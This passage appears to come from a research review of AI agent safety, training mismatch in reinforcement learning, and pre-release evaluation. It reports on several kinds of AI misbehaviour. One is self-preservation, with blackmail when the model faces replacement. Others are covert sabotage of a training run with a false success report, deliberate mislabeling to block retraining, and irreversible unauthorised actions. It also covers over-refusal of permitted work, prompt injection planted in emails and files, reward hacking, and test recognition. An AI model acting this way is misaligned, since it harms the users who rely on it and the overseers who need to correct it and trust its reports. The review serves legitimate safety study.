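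*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports that models working with images refused harmful requests less often when they used tools, partly because the request became less prominent as tool results accumulated. Repeating the request and the image just before the final answer restored some of the refusals.

### Planted instructions and excessive caution

In the tests so far, the requests came from the user. *ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead gave agents harmless work and hid an attacker's instructions in a file of working procedures, an email or a web page that the agent would read along the way. The agents ran in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant with access to a user's files and email. Across 120 scenarios, the attack succeeded 40% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75% against GPT-5.1, with three other models in between. Sonnet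 never forwarded passwords or carried out destructive actions, while GPT-5.1 did each in roughly 60% of the relevant cases.

The paper's main experiment shows how easily outsiders can mislead an agent. Despite the subtitle, "'Safe' LLMs, Unsafe Agents", it doesn't put matching requests to the models in chat, so it can't show whether their refusals carry over to tool use. The surrounding software also affected the results, with attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeding 40% of the time in OpenClaw and 49% in another agent framework. On a sample of eight financial cases, cutting the conversation from 64 turns to 10 lowered the success rate of attacks on Sonnet from 78% to 50%. Wei and colleagues think longer conversations build trust in the workspace, but longer conversations also contain more requests for documents in which the agent can leak something.

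An agent can score well on tests like these by rarely using tools. In Cartagena and Teixeira's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs under a neutral system prompt, far more than any other model, but it used no tools in 74% of runs. Among runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11–24% of the time.

*AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) uses matched tasks to distinguish good judgment from general caution. Each of its 1,000 task families contains four versions of one workflow: ordinary permitted work, permitted work that looks risky, forbidden work that looks routine, and openly harmful work. For example, one version might ask an agent to erase customer records and include written approval, in which case the agent should erase them. Another might describe the same deletion as routine tidying when the files show that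 nobody may delete the records, in which case the agent should stop.

GPT-5.5 avoided harm in 99.5% of the forbidden tasks that looked routine but completed only 28.7% of the permitted tasks that looked risky. The corresponding figures were 99.9% and 40.4% for Claude Opus 4.8, and 99.5% and 58.7% for Kimi K3. SmolLM3-3B, a small model, avoided harm in 79% of the forbidden tasks but completed under 5% of the permitted ones, so its safety score is weak evidence about its judgment.

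Most of the larger models' failures on permitted work probably don't come from a lack of ability. An "uncensored" version of Qwen3.8-27B completed 90% of the risky-looking permitted tasks, compared with 37% for the standard version, but its safety on the forbidden ones was 66%, compared with the standard version's 97%. Yang and colleagues also trained a small add-on that revises an agent's reasoning before each action, using what the agent has found so far. Across ten configurations, the add-on raised completion of the permitted tasks by an average of 18 percentage points and safety on the forbidden ones by 5, without changing the agents' weights.

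### The blackmail scenario

In June 2025, Anthropic published experiments on agents that harm their employer without being asked. In the main scenario, a model called Alex manages email for a fictional company, Summit Bridge, with instructions to serve American interests. Emails in the inbox show that an executive, Kyle Johnson, is having an affair and will replace the model that afternoon with a system that has more global goals. Other emails suggest that arguing with Johnson would fail and that nobody who could overrule him is reachable. The model can send emails without approval, so it can threaten to reveal the affair.

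Anthropic ran the scenario 100 times on each of 16 models. In a second version, it removed the instructed goal and stated that the replacement would have the same priorities as the current model. The table gives blackmail rates for some of the models.

| Model | Replacement and conflicting goals | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
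| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict, no model blackmailed anyone. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage lowered its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

These rates don't estimate how often blackmail would happen in a real office. The researchers rewrote the prompts repeatedly to make two Claude models misbehave, and they deliberately closed off the harmless options. Anthropic also warns of a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which the affair may have looked like something the model was supposed to use because there were so few other details.

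*Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* reports lower blackmail rates, from 0% to 28%, in seven smaller models. A Gemma model with 12 billion parameters blackmailed about nine times as often as a Llama model with 70 billion, so size alone doesn't determine the rate.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* reports that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on this test, never resorting to blackmail, after Anthropic found its safety training lacking and changed it. The models may have scored well partly because they recognized the test, which is why Anthropic withheld full results for Haiku 4.5 in the safety report quoted by Willison (2025).

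### New scenarios in 2026

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models for other failures. In most scenarios, another model played the people around the agent, and each tested model had 20 runs. The team searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios against particular models, so the failure rates can't be used to rank the models.

In one scenario, an agent at an AI company has objected to a training run that would alter how another model reports on itself, and the project lead has overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the run 19 times out of 20, 11 of them secretly. In the main example, it replaced a data file with zeros so the run changed nothing, and reported success. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never did. But most of those ten sometimes blocked or changed the run without permission and told the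 team. Claude Opus 4.6 did this 13 times.

Another scenario put the agent on the laptop of a founder who was closing a company and hiding a $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 altered the records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.8 in one and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. In some other runs, GPT-5.5 noticed the fraud and warned investors from the founder's laptop after he had told it to stop. Lynch and colleagues count this as a failure too, because the model could have refused without taking an irreversible step on its own.

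In a third experiment, which needed no tools, models labeled whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. The other model had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74% of the time when told that a "non-compliant" label would help train such refusals away, and 3% of the time when told that a "compliant" label would do so. Other companies' models mislabeled far less often, but the team had chosen refusals that Claude models tend to consider right.

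In a story about a misleading safety claim, Claude Opus 4.5 acted less directly. After the company's software blocked its email to outside auditors, the model gave evidence to a hesitant junior employee and helped her word a question for a channel shared with other companies. Models rarely sent confidential information out themselves, doing so in at most three of 20 runs.

### Four explanations

None of these comparisons changes a model's training, so they can't show that a lack of safety training with tools caused the gap. Cartagena and Teixeira favor that explanation because human raters mostly judged text, but they call it a hypothesis. Rodríguez and colleagues say they cannot tell which stage of training produced the difference. The matched designs do provide evidence against the explanation that models lack the ability to avoid unsafe calls. In Gupta and colleagues' study, for instance,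 adding safety reminders to the system prompt cut Gemma's rate of unsafe calls from 25% to 3% on requests it had refused in chat.

Agents also have more opportunities to do harm. That could explain some failures in ClawSafety and the summer 2026 scenarios, which run for many steps. It can't explain the gap that Gupta and colleagues found, because they scored one output per request and never executed the calls. Opportunity isn't enough to produce blackmail either. In Anthropic's control runs, the models could read about the affair and send email, but none made a threat.

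The blackmail result is the most open to the objection that the model was role-playing. To examine this, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. The model blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it said it was in a test. This counts against the idea that it misbehaved because it had spotted a test. But a model trained on stories might still continue this one in the expected way without classifying it as fiction, since characters in a thriller also treat events as real. The control runs don't rule this out, because removing the threat also removes the plot. Role-play is a much weaker explanation for Yu and colleagues' results, because a bank transfer over a limit has no such plot.

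Training that rewards finished tasks could outweigh caution even if it covered tools thoroughly, and that would be a fault in the reward. Several results fit this explanation. Refusals fell further when Rodríguez and colleagues told models to act, GPT-4.1 stopped blackmailing when it had no goal to protect, and many models tidied the founder's records as asked. Other results don't fit. Llama broke the transfer limit least often in emergencies, when the pressure to finish should have been greatest, and GPT-5.5 left undone most of the AgentBoundary tasks that looked risky but were permitted. The models that sabotaged the training run or falsified labels were failing at their assigned task, apparently to protect something they had learned to value. More practice with tools would not obviously fix that, since the false labels appeared in a single written reply.

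## Experiments on numerical mismatch in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on text it has just generated, so its training prefixes should match those it encounters in use. But one program usually generates the text and another computes the updates, and the two produce slightly different probabilities from the same weights. Engineers can remove this numerical mismatch completely without changing the rest of training, so experiments can show unusually clearly what the mismatch causes.

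### Two programs with the same weights

Generating text takes up most of the time in reinforcement learning, about 80% of each training cycle according to a measurement cited in *FP8-RL* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Developers therefore use a program such as vLLM or SGLang, here called the generator, to produce replies to many prompts quickly, one token at a time. A separate program, the trainer, then processes each finished reply all at once, recomputes its probabilities and updates the weights.

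Both programs round their intermediate results, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in a 4-bit format that cannot represent 2.5 and rounds it to 2. In that format, (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 = 3, but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) = 2. Language models more often use BF16, a 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.008. The number of prompts a program handles at once can also change the order of its additions.

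For a token yₜ that the generator has written, the mismatch is the difference between the two log-probabilities:

δₜ = log p_train(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log p_gen(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Adding these differences over a reply of T tokens and taking the exponential gives the importance ratio,

ρ = exp(δ₁ + … + δ_T) = p_train(y | x) / p_gen(y | x)

If the trainer assigns a reply twice the probability that the generator does, ρ is 2. Counting that reply twice in the update corrects for the generator producing it too rarely.

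Suppose the differences are independent, center on zero and have a typical size of 0.01. Over 10,000 tokens they partly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. The ratio is then typically off by a factor of e, or about 2.7. For a 100-token reply, the typical factor is only about 1.1. If all 10,000 differences were positive, their sum would be 100 and the ratio would be e¹⁰⁰, so a small consistent bias distorts the ratio far more than random noise of the same size.

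In practice, the difference between the generator and the trainer varies greatly from token to token. Zhong, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, found that the average difference in Qwen3-1.7B was small but that it was close to 1.0 for some tokens. In one reply from Qwen3-8B, the generator wrote "The problem states that there exist real numbers", while the trainer's most probable continuation after "states" was a colon and a line break.

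### Training with and without the mismatch

To test whether such differences matter, Zhong and colleagues built VeXact, a generator whose probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit. It runs the same model code as the trainer and adds numbers in a fixed order regardless of how many prompts it is processing. They trained models once with VeXact and once with vLLM, keeping the data, reward and algorithm the same.

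With vLLM, Qwen3-30B-A3B improved at mathematics until about step 280. Its training reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the model kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME score of 0.534. These runs used REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes one update from each batch of replies.

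The team then trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, a widely used algorithm that compares several replies to the same prompt. With VeXact, the training reward stayed around 0.93. With vLLM in its usual set-up, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 within 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to almost zero after step 1,665. Training with VeXact was also more stable on another dataset, with a Llama model and with two other random seeds. Since only the generator differed, the mismatch must have caused the collapse in these runs.

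Updates should make tokens from better-than-average replies more probable and tokens from worse ones less probable. Zhong and colleagues found that the probabilities of 17.3% of tokens moved in the wrong direction during the first ten steps of a run on grade-school mathematics, and that none did with VeXact.

Marek and Ryabinin explain how such small errors can build up, using an example in which every reply earns a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. The updates would average zero if the two programs agreed, but when they disagree, the updates pull the trainer toward the generator's probabilities. This would be harmless if the generator stayed fixed, because the trainer would eventually match it. But after each step the generator receives the trainer's new weights, adds the same bias again and moves further away.

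In symbols, let R be the reward and s the change in the weights that would make the chosen token more probable. Averaged over the generator's text, the update is

E[R s] = E[R] E[s] + Cov(R, s)

The covariance reflects which tokens led to reward. The other term, which Marek and Ryabinin call drift, depends on reward only through its average, and it is zero when the programs agree. Their correction, score centering, subtracts E[s] from s at every token. To test the explanation, they slightly altered the generator's weights. Rewarding successful replies with 1 and failures with 0 gave stable training when the generator never changed, but it was the least stable of the reward schemes they tried when the generator took new weights from the trainer after every step.

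However, a mismatch does not always ruin training. Qwen3-30B-A3B trained stably for 800 steps without any correction when the generator rounded its numbers only mildly. Marek and Ryabinin had trouble finding naturally occurring mismatches severe enough to reveal differences between the best remedies in the few hours of computing they allowed for each.

### The dispute over precision

In October 2025, Qi, Liu and colleagues attributed the mismatch to BF16 itself in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*. FP16 also has 16 bits, but it uses three more for precision and three fewer for range, so its rounding steps are eight times finer. Developers had preferred BF16 because its wide range makes pretraining easier, but Qi and colleagues argue that this range is unnecessary once pretraining has settled the size of a model's numbers.

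The test used 1,460 mathematics problems that a model with 1.5 billion parameters already solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A sound algorithm should bring the model's accuracy on these problems close to 100%. In BF16, plain GRPO peaked at 73% in one software framework and 84% in another, then collapsed. In FP16, training stayed stable and accuracy reached 99%. Keeping the trainer in BF16 and running the generator in 32-bit precision also prevented collapse, but made generation almost three times slower.

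In *Beyond Precision* (February 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues disputed this. Their FP16 run of Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed much as their BF16 run had. They also found that the mismatch grew during training along with noise in the updates, and that a tenfold cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, suppressed the mismatch. If the mismatch came from rounding error unrelated to the model's state, lowering the learning rate should not suppress it.

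Their remedy is based on the length of the replies, which tripled within a few steps well before the collapse. They prove that the error in the update is at most proportional to the square of the reply length, for much the same reason as in Ross and Bagnell's bound: a difference at one token changes the prefix of every later token. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the surge in length came at about step 110. Halving the learning rate every 204 steps prevented the collapse, while halving it every 250 steps only delayed the collapse.

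These findings are compatible with a numerical cause. Rounding can start the disagreement and training can enlarge it. If that happened here, smaller updates would slow the growth, and VeXact would prevent the disagreement from starting. The two FP16 results are harder to reconcile. The teams trained different models on different problems, and FP16 reduces rounding error without removing it, so it may be enough in only some runs.

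In *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (October 2026), Ke, Cai and Wang found that having the generator and trainer round the same way mattered more for stability than precision did. Compiling a program merges some of its operations, so the intermediate results stay in 32 bits instead of being rounded to BF16. The researchers ran the generator and the trainer each with and without compilation. Training was stable when both or neither were compiled, and collapsed when only one was. When the trainer was uncompiled, switching the generator from compiled to uncompiled restored stability, even though uncompiled programs round more often.

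Ke and colleagues then changed where the trainer rounds numbers, but only in the calculation that encodes each token's position. This prevented collapse in all four models they trained, although at fixed weights it lowered the average mismatch by only 3–22% in the three models where they measured it. The average mismatch is therefore a poor guide to whether training will collapse. They suggest that errors in some places affect the updates more than errors in others, but they have not shown why. All four models were Qwen models, and all the training problems were mathematical.

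### Capping the importance ratio

Developers can also leave the mismatch in place and correct for it by multiplying each update by the importance ratio. In theory this removes the bias. In practice, a few tokens or replies with enormous ratios can dominate the update, so most methods truncate the ratio at a cap C:

weight = min(ρ, C)

Some methods cap each token's ratio, exp(δₜ), and others cap the ratio for the whole reply. Another approach discards any reply whose ratio exceeds the cap. In Qi and colleagues' comparison, this was the only correction that kept BF16 training stable, though the model learned slowly and peaked at 95%. Zhong and colleagues came close to VeXact's results by capping token ratios and discarding replies with a large total mismatch.

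Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a fixed cap treats different disagreements alike. Take two tokens with a ratio of 1.5. If the trainer gives one a probability of 0.3, the generator gave it 0.2, which is a modest difference. If the trainer gives the other 0.99, the generator gave it 0.66. The trainer's odds on that token are 99 to 1 and the generator's only about 2 to 1. Their cap therefore tightens as the trainer's probability p rises:

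weight = min(exp(δₜ), 1 + λ(1 − p))

With the paper's setting of λ = 2.3, the first token keeps its weight of 1.5, and the second token's weight drops to about 1.02. The table shows each method's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks over three training runs.

| Model | Before training | No correction | FP16 | Fixed cap | Cap that tightens with p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 28.9% | 31.0% | 31.0% | 31.4% | 34.8% |
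| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 35.2% | 35.8% | 36.1% | 36.0% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 67.8% | 68.3% | 68.5% | 69.1% | 69.9% |

The new cap performed best on all three models, but by less than one percentage point over the next-best method. The uncorrected models still improved slightly, so in this experiment the mismatch reduced the accuracy gained from training by a few points but did not destroy the models.

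### Mixture-of-experts models

All three models in the table are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small subnetworks, or experts, and use only a few of them for each token. At each layer, a router scores the experts and picks the highest-scoring ones. If two experts are nearly tied for the last place, a tiny rounding difference can make the generator use one and the trainer the other, so they process the same token with different weights.

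*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens in Qwen3-30B-A3B, on about 20 million tokens of mathematics. The two programs chose different experts in roughly 10% of routing decisions, and 94% of tokens had at least one such difference. The average mismatch was 2.4 times that of an 8-billion-parameter dense model (one without experts). Tokens whose two probabilities differed by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common as in the dense model.

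Their remedy is to record which experts the generator chose and make the trainer use the same ones. This halved the average mismatch and slowed training by 3.45%. In one comparison, plain GRPO reached an average of 62.2% on mathematics tests before collapsing at step 60, while the version with recorded choices reached 71.8% and was still stable when training ended at step 180. On a software engineering task with many turns of tool use, plain GRPO collapsed after about 90 steps, and recording the choices raised the score from 31.8% to 38.6%.

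Routing may also explain why FP16 helped so little in Yu and colleagues' experiment, since finer rounding makes near-ties less likely to flip but doesn't ensure that the routers choose the same experts. Qi and colleagues found that FP16 improved training for a mixture-of-experts model, though, so this too may depend on the set-up. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) adds that routing interacts with staleness, the difference that arises when the trainer has updated its weights since the generator produced the text.

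Staleness is hard to avoid when training agents, because some runs finish in minutes and others take hours or days. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a system in which generation and training share one engine and one copy of the weights. The system also records expert choices and computes its final scores in 32 bits, but it still trains on some stale text. According to *Regularized Score Centering* (2026), score centering sustained learning on mathematics but failed in Crafter, a survival game, even though the generator received new weights equally often in both. An action in the game changes which choices come next, so old runs can become a poor guide to the situations the current model would face.

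### Lower scores and misaligned behavior

These experiments measure reward, accuracy and training stability, nearly always on mathematics. None tests whether a model deceives users, takes unsafe actions or cheats to obtain reward, and there appears to be no published evidence that numerical mismatch causes any of these behaviors. Research on misalignment in reinforcement learning has looked mainly at the reward. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) reviews work on agents that write the expected test answers into their code and agents that learn harmful actions while pursuing a task's reward.

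A full collapse is also unlikely to reach users, because developers can see the scores fall. A mild mismatch that leaves the scores intact would be harder to notice. Drift changes the weights without regard to which tokens earned the reward, so it could conceivably weaken habits from earlier safety training that the current reward doesn't measure. Researchers could easily test this with VeXact by training two copies of a model on tasks that allow cheating, one with the mismatch and one without, then comparing how often each cheats and how often it refuses harmful requests.

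### Serving errors

Numerical differences can also affect a model after training. Qi and colleagues point out that updates improve the model as the trainer computes it, while users receive text from a generator. Companies may run the same model on several kinds of hardware, each with its own software. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes how errors in this software made Claude's answers worse for several weeks.

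One of the errors began with a numerical mismatch. Claude computed next-token probabilities in BF16, but the compiler for Google's TPU chips converted some operations to 32 bits. Operations that should have identified the same token as most probable sometimes identified different ones, and the most probable token was dropped from consideration. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 it rewrote the code to fix the precision problem and removed the workaround. Removing it exposed a different bug in a fast method for finding the most probable tokens. With some model set-ups, and depending on how many requests the chips processed together, that method could pick entirely the wrong tokens.

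The other two errors did not involve rounding. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer contexts. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The other error occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts, or obvious syntax errors into code.

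Anthropic's tests before release did not detect the decline that users reported. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, so a corrupted token may not change the final answer that a benchmark scores. The company also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and that its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where the problems occurred. The symptoms varied between platforms, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic reported degraded quality but did not describe any deceptive or unauthorized behavior. It has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve users.

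## Studies that check pre-release tests against real use

Anthropic's tests missed a decline in the quality of Claude's answers that users reported. Besides serving errors, the gap between fixed tests and live use can also leave misbehavior undetected until after release. Researchers on self-driving cars measured this gap years before chatbot developers did, because they could score a program on recorded driving and then let it drive in a simulator.

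### Recorded driving and actual driving

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained 45 networks to steer from camera images by copying an expert, and tested each at several stages of training. The offline score was the average squared difference between the network's steering and the expert's on recorded drives. The online score was the share of 25 trips that the network completed when it steered the car. In a simulated town that was new to the networks, the correlation between the two scores was only 0.39 after the team excluded the half of the models with the worst offline scores.

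Two of the networks had the same average error in that town, 0.0066, but one completed 56% of its trips and the other only 4%. The less successful network was trained on images from a single forward-facing camera and on the driving of an expert who never strayed off course, though the two networks may also have differed in other settings.

An average error doesn't show whether mistakes cancel out or add up. Suppose one program steers alternately one degree too far left and one degree too far right, while another always steers one degree too far left. Both have a mean squared error of 1, but the first wobbles along its lane and the second leaves the road. The second car is then in situations that the expert's recorded drives don't include, the kind that give rise to Ross and Bagnell's quadratic bound, so a test on those drives cannot show how it would cope.

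Recordings that covered more situations made the offline score more informative. Adding noise to the expert's controls, so that the recordings included recoveries, raised the correlation to 0.54. Adding side cameras, which show the road roughly as a car pointing off course would see it, raised it to 0.77. Only the test data changed, so missing situations must explain much of the weak correlation. Scoring only whether the network chose left, right or straight ahead also helped, giving a correlation of 0.65 on the original recordings.

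Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, repeated the comparison with 82 variants of a newer model on longer routes, using an online score that also penalized collisions and traffic violations. The two scoring rules that had done best in 2018 now had correlations of 0.22 and 0.56 with the online score. Giving more weight to errors where the network was uncertain raised the correlation to 0.69. Recorded driving is mostly uneventful, so the few moments when a crash is possible have little effect on an ordinary average. Many of the variants were the same network at different stages of training or with parts randomly switched off, so they were not 82 independent designs.

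### Simulated customers

Static tests of chatbots have the same weakness, which developers can get around by simulating the user. Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues did this in *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) for an agent that helps customers of the Brazilian bank Nubank with their payment cards. Language models played the customers and made up the results of the agent's tool calls. The team took four versions of the agent that had already served real customers and used the same five automated checks to compare 250 simulated conversations per version with 1,000 real ones.

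The simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.74. With only four versions, that is weak evidence, since four pairs of random numbers would reach 0.74 or higher about 13% of the time. The simulation correctly identified the best and worst versions but swapped the two in the middle. A simpler simulator, in which a model received the same background information but no detailed plan for each customer, ranked the best version last. Customers in the main simulation also wrote much more than real ones, with about 15% writing 200 words or more, compared with 0.1% of real customers.

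Nubank used the simulator to choose among five versions of a successor agent, then gave the winner to some customers in a live experiment. The share of cases that customers resolved without asking for a person was 4.9 percentage points higher with the winner than with the old agent. The experiment did not compare the winner with the versions the simulation had ranked lower, so it cannot confirm that the simulation ranked them correctly. The simulator also invented its tool results, so the simulation did not test the bank's actual systems.

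### Replaying real conversations

A developer that already has millions of users can test a new model on real conversations instead of invented ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI forecasts a new model's behavior from conversations that people had with the previous one. After software has removed identifying details, the team samples user messages at random from recent ChatGPT traffic. It then deletes everything after the sampled message in each conversation and has the unreleased model write the next reply.

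An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehavior. GPT-5 Thinking then grades each reply for 20 known kinds, such as disallowed sexual content, reinforcing a user's delusions, or lying about what a tool returned. The share of replies showing each kind is the forecast. After release, the team applies the same graders to the new model's real conversations and compares the rates.

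Williams and colleagues checked forecasts for three releases, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. The team finalized the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release, because it had improved the simulation in the meantime, but before looking at the outcomes.

The simulation was compared with a test OpenAI already used for release decisions, made up of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. The test covers nine kinds of disallowed content. Across the three releases, there were 13 cases in which the real rate of one of these kinds rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the older test in 7 (54%). Three of the older test's six misses concerned extremist content. No model had produced any in response to the selected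 prompts, so the test could not detect a change. Excluding that category narrows the gap to 9 out of 10 for the simulation and 7 out of 10 for the older test.

The forecasts were also roughly the right size. Across 60 of them, the logarithms of the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. However, some kinds of misbehavior are far more common than others, so any forecast that put them in roughly the right order would have a high correlation, including a forecast that the rates would not change. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer than that forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse.

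The table gives some of the forecasts, as cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
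| Stating facts its own reasoning rejects | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Two categories had the most influence on the overall comparison between the simulation and the no-change forecast. The simulation gained by correctly predicting that lying about tools would triple, but lost about as much by wrongly predicting that false statements of fact would halve. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer than the no-change forecast in 8. Developers most want to know about changes of this size, but they cannot tell in advance which categories will have them.

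### Calculator hacking

The simulation's worst prediction was for calculator hacking, in which a model does arithmetic with its web browser tool but behaves as though it had run a search. Users may then believe that the model looked something up. The simulation predicted that this behavior would almost disappear in GPT-5.4, but it tripled, to 21 times the predicted rate.

The method was better at discovering calculator hacking than at forecasting how common it would be. The behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1. When Williams and colleagues later simulated that model's release using older conversations, they found the behavior in their audit, so OpenAI could have known about it before release. GPT-5.1 also did it at a similar rate when it continued public conversations from 2023 and 2024, so it cannot have copied the habit from its own earlier replies. Williams and colleagues class it as reward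 hacking, meaning that a model finds an unintended way to score well in training. If so, a faulty reward caused the behavior and the simulation only revealed it.

### The older model's replies

In a deployment simulation, the new model continues conversations in which another model wrote the earlier replies. These are off-policy prefixes, so the method measures how much it matters who wrote the history. Let r(X→Y) be the rate of some misbehavior when model X answers prefixes from model Y's deployment, and r(X) the rate when X is really in use. The forecast for GPT-5.4 is r(5.4→5.2). Its error is the product of two ratios:

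r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first ratio compares old prefixes with new ones, using the same model in the same simulator. The second compares the simulator with reality. The two errors can offset each other. For example, if the old prefixes doubled a rate and the simulator cut it to a quarter, the forecast would be half the true rate.

The largest errors came from the simulator. Williams and colleagues estimate that if it had matched reality perfectly, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They suspect the main cause was generating the replies with different software from what serves users, a mismatch they have since corrected. Tools add to the problem because a web search run months later can return different results.

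This is evidence against a large effect of off-policy histories in ordinary chat. The two sets of prefixes differed in their users, their dates and the model that wrote the replies, yet no category's rate changed by more than a factor of about 2.5. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related, and even the most common misbehavior in the table occurred in only about 0.3% of GPT-5.4's replies, so replacing one model's history with the other's seldom adds or removes a bad reply. In the planted-error experiments, by contrast, researchers filled the history with mistakes. A small average effect in ordinary chat does not rule out a large effect in the rare conversation that has already gone wrong.

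The simulation also stops after one reply, so it cannot show how users would have reacted to the new model. In early trials, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. Changes in a model's behavior while it is in use may be a bigger concern. Misbehavior rates typically varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI revises its system prompts. Williams and colleagues therefore suggest using the most recent conversations available.

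### Simulated tools

Agents are harder to simulate because one run can include hundreds of tool calls, many of which depend on files or services that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model repeat those calls on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had GPT-5.4 simulate the tool results. They used about 120,000 runs by OpenAI employees of Codex, the company's programming agent.

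To check how realistic the simulations were, the researchers showed another copy of GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated ending of the same run and asked which was real. With a basic simulator, it chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services. With these additions, GPT-5.4 chose the simulated ending 49.5% of the time, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing.

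A judge from a different model family might detect differences that GPT-5.4 misses. Also, as with the recorded driving, the original run is less useful to the simulator when the new model makes different calls from the old one, which is when a forecast would be most useful.

### Public conversations

Outside researchers cannot see OpenAI's traffic, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. When the team used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, the prediction was right 63.9% of the time.

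WildChat's prefixes come from much older models, but they provide only limited further evidence that the author of the history matters little. In about two-thirds of the conversations sampled in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), the user wrote only one or two messages, so the prefix contains at most one reply by the older model. Sheahan and Carroll also found that errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to agent work, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task. Old chats contain little agent work.

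Sheahan and Carroll also had 15 models from four companies answer WildChat messages and used GPT-5.4 to flag misaligned replies. For 11 of the models, they could compare the resulting ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long conversations to provoke serious misbehavior. The two rankings were nearly identical, with a rank correlation of 0.97. They say they don't know which of two explanations is right. Ordinary chats may reveal a general tendency that also affects behavior when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults such as invented facts, in which case neither ranking would be much evidence about rare, serious ones.

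### Models that recognize tests

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability or tendency to recognize that it is being tested, can make the gap between tests and use worse than ordinary covariate shift does. Under covariate shift, the model responds to a given input the same way in tests and in use, so a test misleads developers only because it leaves some inputs out, and they can improve it by adding those inputs. A model that recognizes tests may respond differently to the same request in use. Adding more tests that it recognizes then only gives a more precise measurement of how it behaves when tested.

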